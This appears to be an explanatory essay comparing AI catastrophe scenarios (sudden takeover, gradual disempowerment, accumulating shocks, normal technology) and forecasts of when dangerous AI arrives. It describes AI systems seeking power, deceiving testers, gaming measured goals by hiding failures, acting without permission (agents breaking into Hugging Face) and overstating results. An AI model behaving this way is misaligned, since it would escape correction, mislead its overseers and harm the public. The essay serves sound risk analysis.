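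In *AI 2027*, humans probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, two and a half years before the deaths. In between, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people mock those who predicted disaster.

*AI 2027* also gives a short summary of a "slowdown" ending, in which outside researchers join the project, OpenBrain switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee of humans keeps control. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* describes only the race ending as realistic and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles."

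Kokotajlo and his co-authors trusted the later part of their story much less than the earlier part. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were later. They thought that year's progress from a competent research engineer to a system better than humans at everything could plausibly go five times slower or faster than in the story. If it were five times slower, OpenBrain's committee would have months of odd test results to investigate instead of a few tense weeks.

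### A gradual loss of influence

Humans could also lose power without any system planning to take it. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure. A police force can train an AI system to reduce reported crime far more easily than to prevent crime. At first, reported crime and actual crime fall together. As the system improves, it also learns to lower reported crime by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Companies that maximise recorded profit and legislators who want to look effective face the same problem.

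For a while people notice problems with the measures and fix them, but eventually the systems become too complicated for people to fix. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the essay describes a more violent catastrophe. Training may produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Tests for good behaviour would then favour the systems best at passing tests. Once society depends on enough of these systems, a war or a serious cyberattack could make many of them fail at once, and the influence-seeking systems would gain more by seizing control in the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano adds that if operators are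 good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to alarm anyone before one that people can't recover from.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano said that the point of no return comes when people delegate their work to AI. He argued that once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, the AI workers are more powerful than people and could stop them from taking the work back.

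*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could unfold without influence-seeking AI, even if every system does what its owner asks. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mainly because they cannot run without people. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most companies have to please people to make money. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the police, institutions can neglect people with much less harm to themselves.

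Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to states that live off oil and so have less need to listen to their citizens. Norway has earned a fortune from oil for half a century and remains a democracy, so such neglect isn't inevitable. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

Fixing one institution can weaken people's control over another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Rules that keep humans in charge of companies cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries without such rules may grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

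Suggested measures to track include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. More familiar statistics could be falsely reassuring. In one simple model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a finance ministry that relied on wages would at first see no sign of trouble.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. There is good reason to question this assumption, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and might use them to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues could best reply that international competition punishes any country that stops alone. The strength of that reply depends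 on whether the leading countries can agree to stop together.

A gradual loss of control could still happen soon. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 40% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the following decade. Forecasters also need to decide whether their question covers such a loss. If every system does what its owner intended, no individual system is misaligned, so a question about "catastrophe from misaligned AI" might exclude this scenario.

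### Small shocks that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" route to existential catastrophe, in which harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass critical thresholds. For example, weak computer security and damaged political institutions, neither of which would end civilisation by itself, could together leave it so fragile that an otherwise survivable crisis causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh thinks researchers overlook this route when they define an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, as the philosopher Toby Ord and some others do.

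Suppose a country's ability to absorb shocks starts at 100 points. Harms from AI remove eight points a year and repairs restore five. At the start, a disaster that removes 40 points would leave the country with 60. After 20 years, its capacity has fallen to 40, and the same disaster would leave it with zero. An inquiry would probably blame the disaster, although the country would have survived it easily two decades earlier.

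Kasirzadeh worries that institutions could break, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about them working well without people. Chin cites a theory of industrial accidents that makes Kasirzadeh's concern more plausible. In that theory, when a system is complex and its parts depend closely on one another, minor failures can interact and cause a disaster even though each part appears to work as intended.

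The weakness of the accumulative account is that nobody knows where the thresholds are, so almost any bad news about AI can count as a step towards collapse, and good years don't count against it. Societies also learn from shocks. Flying, for example, became much safer because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their planes and procedures. For the account to be right, damage has to outpace repair for years and across many institutions. Governments could check for this by recording how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to recover from each serious incident.

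### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people who warn about losing control of AI misjudge what kind of technology it is. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and mostly under human direction. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century but took decades to benefit much from them, because they first had to reorganise their factories around the motors.

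Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from what people let it do. A model may improve within weeks, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, train staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Adoption is slowest where errors can kill. On this view, AI gains power mainly when people give it permissions, which they can refuse each time. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that misunderstood instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would already have failed at many smaller jobs, so no sensible organisation would put it in charge of anything important.

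The argument that institutions change slowly is strongest against the later steps of a sudden takeover. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months, generals agree to take humans out of the loop, and a new robot industry reaches a million machines a month within about a year. Armies and bureaucracies rarely change that fast. If these steps took 15 years, people would have many more chances to notice that Agent-5's advice tended to serve its own interests.

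Critics have stronger objections to the earlier steps. OpenBrain speeds up its research by using its own models in-house, which requires no customers, hospital trials or retrained workforce. It also keeps its best systems private, so slow public adoption is weak evidence of how advanced they are. A capable AI system could help a company reorganise around it, which electric motors could not do for factories. Small jobs are also a poor test of a system that behaves well only until it can win. AI systems also sometimes act without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

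Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about adoption, so rapid gains in what AI can do don't settle this dispute. A better test is how much authority organisations hand to AI systems, and how soon after the systems become able to use it. The two sides are closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. In late 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint article agreeing that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

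### Comparing the accounts

| Account | Speed | Warning signs | Last point at which action helps | Policies that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Months from automated AI research to loss of control | Research speeding up inside companies; ambiguous signs of deception in tests | Before a misaligned system designs its successor or becomes indispensable to the government | Verified international slowdown; outside access to unreleased systems; AI reasoning that people can read |
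| Gradual loss | Years to decades | AI making more decisions and earning more of national income; laws that people can't follow | While companies and states still need human work and consent, with no clear date | Human approval of major decisions, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic bodies, all coordinated between countries |
| Accumulating shocks | Years of erosion, then quick collapse | Slower recovery from each incident; damage spreading from one sector to another | Before the triggering crisis | Backup systems, manual alternatives and faster repair of weak institutions |
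| Normal technology | Decades | Accidents and misuse in particular industries | No single point, since people can keep correcting mistakes | Industry safety rules, incident reporting and general resilience |

A policy that suits one account can be useless or harmful under another. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. That would give a committee like OpenBrain's time to investigate. If the loss is gradual, the extra time helps only if governments use it to change how institutions work. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies because they think this concentrates power and leaves society less resilient if the restrictions fail.

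In some accounts, even giving AI systems the right aims would not be enough. It would have prevented Agent-4's betrayal, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can't by itself stop gradual disempowerment. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems have the right aims, but a handful of officials and executives hold power over everyone else.

### How researchers divided the risk

In August 2020 a survey went to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated the probability that it had happened in each of several ways. The options were a takeover by a single hostile superintelligence, each of the two scenarios in Christiano's essay, a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

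The median estimates for the five named scenarios were similar, all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual researchers spread their estimates far less evenly. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. The researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

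The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the scenarios were supposed to cover every possibility. Medians don't have to sum to 100%, even when each person's answers do. If three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, all three medians are 10%. For the same reason, readers can't add the medians for the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two scenarios to get the total for misaligned AI. That sum would be at most 37.5%, but the median of the researchers' own totals for the three was 50%.

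The survey doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, because it asked them to assume that one had happened. An official who put the overall chance at 10% and gave the superintelligence scenario a 12.5% share would put the chance of that scenario at 1.25%. The respondents had chosen to work on AI safety or governance, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *AI 2027* had not yet been published, nor had the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. The size of the "other" category is the finding most likely to still hold. Most of the scenarios that researchers described under it had no public write-up, which should worry any government preparing for only one scenario.

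### Why a detailed story is less likely than it feels

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People often judge otherwise when one event helps to explain the other, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

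AI scenarios invite the same mistake. Take an outline with three steps and some invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- AI automates AI research by 2035: 60%
- the resulting systems have dangerous aims: 50%
- their overseers fail to stop them: 50%

The outline has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. A fuller story might add that China steals a model along the way (40%), that a divided committee votes to carry on (30%) and that the system kills people with a biological weapon (30%). The fuller story has a probability of 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.5%. It is nearly 30 times less likely than the outline, yet most readers would find it more convincing, because they can picture the theft, the vote and the weapon.

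The total danger is greater than the detailed scenario's 0.5%. The outline still has a 15% probability because a catastrophe can happen without the theft or the vote, and gradual losses and accumulated shocks add to that risk. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, but he still expects things to go badly if people can't weed out influence-seeking systems. Refuting one detail of *AI 2027*, or seeing one come true, therefore shows very little about the total risk.

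Reassuring stories have the same weakness. For AI to remain a normal technology, companies have to adopt it slowly, minor failures have to reveal which systems are dangerous, and developers have to keep control of systems they use only internally. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all three would hold only about half the time. People may be less inclined to multiply the probabilities when a story doesn't end in catastrophe.

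In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but argues that working through events in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues defend scenarios on similar grounds, pointing out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That is reasonable when deciding what to rehearse, but a government deciding how much to spend still needs a probability, which it should assign to the scenario's broad outline, not its details.

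One way to find which parts of a scenario its ending depends on is to change the details and see whether the ending stays the same. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) does this for *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. The theft of the model is probably unnecessary too, since a close domestic rival could put the same pressure on OpenBrain's committee. It is much harder to reach the same ending without the step in which a system that nobody can check designs its own successor, so officials have more reason to watch for that than for a theft in February 2027.

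## Estimating when dangerous AI systems will arrive

If the critical step in *AI 2027* is an unchecked system designing its own successor, governments need to know when AI could do this. Forecasters estimate the date either by extending a trend in what AI systems can do or by modelling the forces behind the trend. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought their estimates forward to 2027, largely because of a single report whose most informative evidence is secret.

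### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, maintains one of the most widely used trends. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human takes to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish a three-hour task much faster than a person would.

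*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon, the length of task in human working time that AI can complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

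If the horizon is h hours now and doubles every d months, it will reach H hours after d × log₂(H/h) months. In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.75 times to reach that length. That will take 23 months, until April 2028, if it doubles every four months, and 40 months, until September 2029, if it doubles every seven.

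This calculation assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month in 18 months and passes every length, however long, within 40 months, because the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...) add up to 40. METR found that constant doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but forecasters still disagree about which to expect.

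The latest figure is less direct. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the longest 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, an estimate converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling every four months from May would have produced only 6.2 hours by then. A working month is 2.6 doublings from 26.7 hours, which brings the date forward to July 2027 at the faster rate and March 2028 at the slower one. Either progress sped up sharply over the summer, or the conversion from the index to time horizons is unreliable at lengths that METR has hardly measured.

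### When benchmarks run out and trends bend

METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on five of them and estimated how long the others would take.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months METR had measured one model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the forecast already seemed too low. But Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so measurement error alone could move an extrapolated date by 15 months at the faster doubling rate and 25 months at the slower one.

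Harder tasks take a long time to write, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to address this problem with a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's time horizons on automatically scored tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how well models can decide what to research.

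Equal steps on the scale also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about six minutes, so the very fast growth since 2024 includes part of this easier range. Above 30 minutes, equal steps are much closer to equally hard, so the more recent gains are harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale.

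A trend can also slow because its cause runs out. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis published after METR's January update, attributes much of the recent rapid growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on this stage while it was a small share of the budget, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The analysis therefore predicted that growth in horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027.

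### Cotra's biological anchors

The main reason to model a trend's causes directly is that extrapolating the trend doesn't show when one of them is about to run out. The best-known early attempt was a draft report that Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

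Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points, or "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs by the age of 30, which is about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ a second. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, perhaps 10⁴¹ operations. The other anchors fell between these and were estimates of the computation needed to train an artificial network roughly as capable as a brain. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The median date was around 2050.

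Cotra's projection of algorithmic progress was far too slow. It assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but in 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over a decade, halving every eight months cuts the requirement by a factor of about 33,000, compared with 16 for halving every two and a half years.

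Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Readers of Astral Codex Ten later argued about whether one bad input explained all of the error. One suspected that social pressure had fixed a respectable-sounding answer in advance, and that a better figure for algorithmic progress would have been offset by a change to some other input. The blog's author replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that even a generous reading of it would have given a date much too late. The suspicion is hard to test, but someone building a model with many uncertain inputs can easily adjust them until the answer feels right.

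### The AI Futures Project's model

Cotra's model assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate. In the model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that rate depends on AI itself. The model centers on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. As effective compute grows, AI systems write more of a company's research code and get better at choosing experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. Both changes speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute further. A shortage of computing power for experiments slows this feedback loop.

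The project forecasts several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

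AI that speeds up AI research shortens timelines more if the speedup keeps growing. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace of research. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speedup stays constant, the milestone is about three and a half years away. If the speedup starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year, the milestone is about 21 months away.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measured time horizons were growing faster. The other reason was a judgement by Kokotajlo,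 who was impressed by Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the team had come to distrust this step. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assumed that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

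Three months later the forecast jumped again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times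 the historical rate.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) admits that the team's model had given such a speedup a low probability, less than 4% by November even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. The team responded with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran the full model and kept only the runs that matched a speedup of 1.7. The median date for the milestone in those runs was February 2027, or later when the runs also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

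The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from the same METR estimate. Keeping only the runs that match the estimate also treats it as correct, when a surprising measurement should raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI has sped progress up by 1.7 times or more. If METR would report such a figure 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it isn't, the report should raise the forecaster's probability to 20%, whereas keeping only the matching runs raises it to 100%. The 60% and 10% rates are invented, and the AI Futures Project had other reasons to think its model too slow. But most of the shift to 2027 depends on how reliable the METR estimate is.

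### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The acceleration in the index that METR relied on has another possible explanation. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, which fits this reading, and METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Another year of data should help to settle the matter, because a feedback loop would keep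 raising the pace, while a one-off improvement would leave it steady at its new level.

OpenAI has published more direct evidence. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), it estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These are real tasks that researchers wanted done, which makes them better evidence than a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they assign harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate progress.

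OpenAI has also released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model assigns to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

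AI may not have caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the gains came within a few months from human work and unused computing power that had built up over two years. This is probably the simplest explanation. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

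Loss also misses a large part of what makes models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that loss depends only on the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two general capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

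A randomised experiment is better at isolating what AI contributes. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. The result shows that a newer model can make people much faster at this kind of work, but it is weak evidence about research as a whole because the pilot used one small, well-defined task with a clear score.

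The evidence on inventing new methods is quite different. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six recent models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

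These findings are compatible with a real speedup. If AI makes 70% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest to people, research as a whole goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did that 70% instantly, research could not go more than 3.3 times as fast, because people would still do the other 30% at their usual speed. The runaway growth in the most alarming forecasts requires AI to become good not only at carrying out research but also at choosing problems and inventing approaches, where the public evidence is weakest.

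Better evidence may exist in private. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders know METR's conclusions and which kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's, who saw everything, were unsure how to put it together.

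### Christiano's forecast and the best reply to it

Responding to the METR report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ten days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues on its current course. When Patel asked about the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the next 6 to 12 months, Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

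Dividing 10% by one third does not show that Christiano gives superintelligence a 30% chance of taking over, because the one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that somebody will. Christiano thinks the risk is significantly higher than 10% if developers proceed at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports odds of almost 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, whereas a steady 10% a year would add up to only 27%.

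Part of the worry is that slowing down could be hard once the process is under way. Christiano thinks companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing a powerful system or the methods for building it. If a company paused because its models were behaving strangely, a rival might carry on with the same technology.

The best reply is Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI found with the same models on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. By this calculation, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes. Starting the earlier calculation from 12 minutes gives very different dates for when AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a working month.

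| Starting point, at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, METR's tasks, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 26.7 hours, estimate from other benchmarks, September 2026 | 2.6 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 12 minutes, OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 9.7 | January 2030 | June 2032 |

The choice of starting point matters more than the doubling time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend, so even the dates in the last row could be too early.

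The 12-minute figure should be treated with caution for three reasons. Some of the tasks researchers give the models may be impossible, or so vague that a person would fail at them too, while METR's human times come only from people who succeeded. The figure also depends on requiring 80% reliability. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, and a company that can run many attempts and easily check the results may not need 80%. Finally, Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

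Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that 2027 is the most likely year, but a much weaker reason to rule it out, and informed sceptics generally don't. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He still sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%. Both think their disagreement is small compared with how poorly prepared the world is for either outcome.

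### From a capability date to a catastrophe date

A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 without anyone being harmed that year, or ever. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that people who argue about "timelines" often have different events in mind, from the first system with certain abilities to the death of the last human. Mowshowitz thinks an AI that can automate AI research is somewhat less than 50% likely to appear in 2027, and that humanity could pass the point of no return that year but is unlikely to.

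The gap between a capable system and a catastrophe could be long, as in *AI 2027*, or short. Companies may use a system internally for months before the public hears of it, so outsiders may date its capabilities too late. If the system's aims are sound or its safeguards hold, no catastrophe follows. A catastrophe could also come before such a system exists, because disaster can build up gradually without a superhuman researcher.

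To turn a capability forecast into a risk forecast, an analyst must also estimate the chance of catastrophe within some period after the system arrives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance that humans lose control within three years of its arrival. Systems that arrive by the end of 2027 then contribute 10 percentage points to the risk of losing control by the end of 2030. If the arrival probability is 20% instead, the contribution is 4 points. A proportional error in the chance of losing control would change the result just as much, and no benchmark measures that chance.

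## Estimating the chance that humans lose control

The 20% chance of losing control in that last calculation was invented. One way to estimate the real chance is decomposition, which means splitting the path to catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. For three steps, this gives P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The formula is exact even when the steps depend on each other, so errors come from the estimates people put into it and from leaving out catastrophes that follow other paths.

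### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break this probability into parts is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

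| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Main reason for doubt | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI may progress too slowly | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency | 20.8% |
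| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act in time | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | People may contain it | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future | 5.1% |

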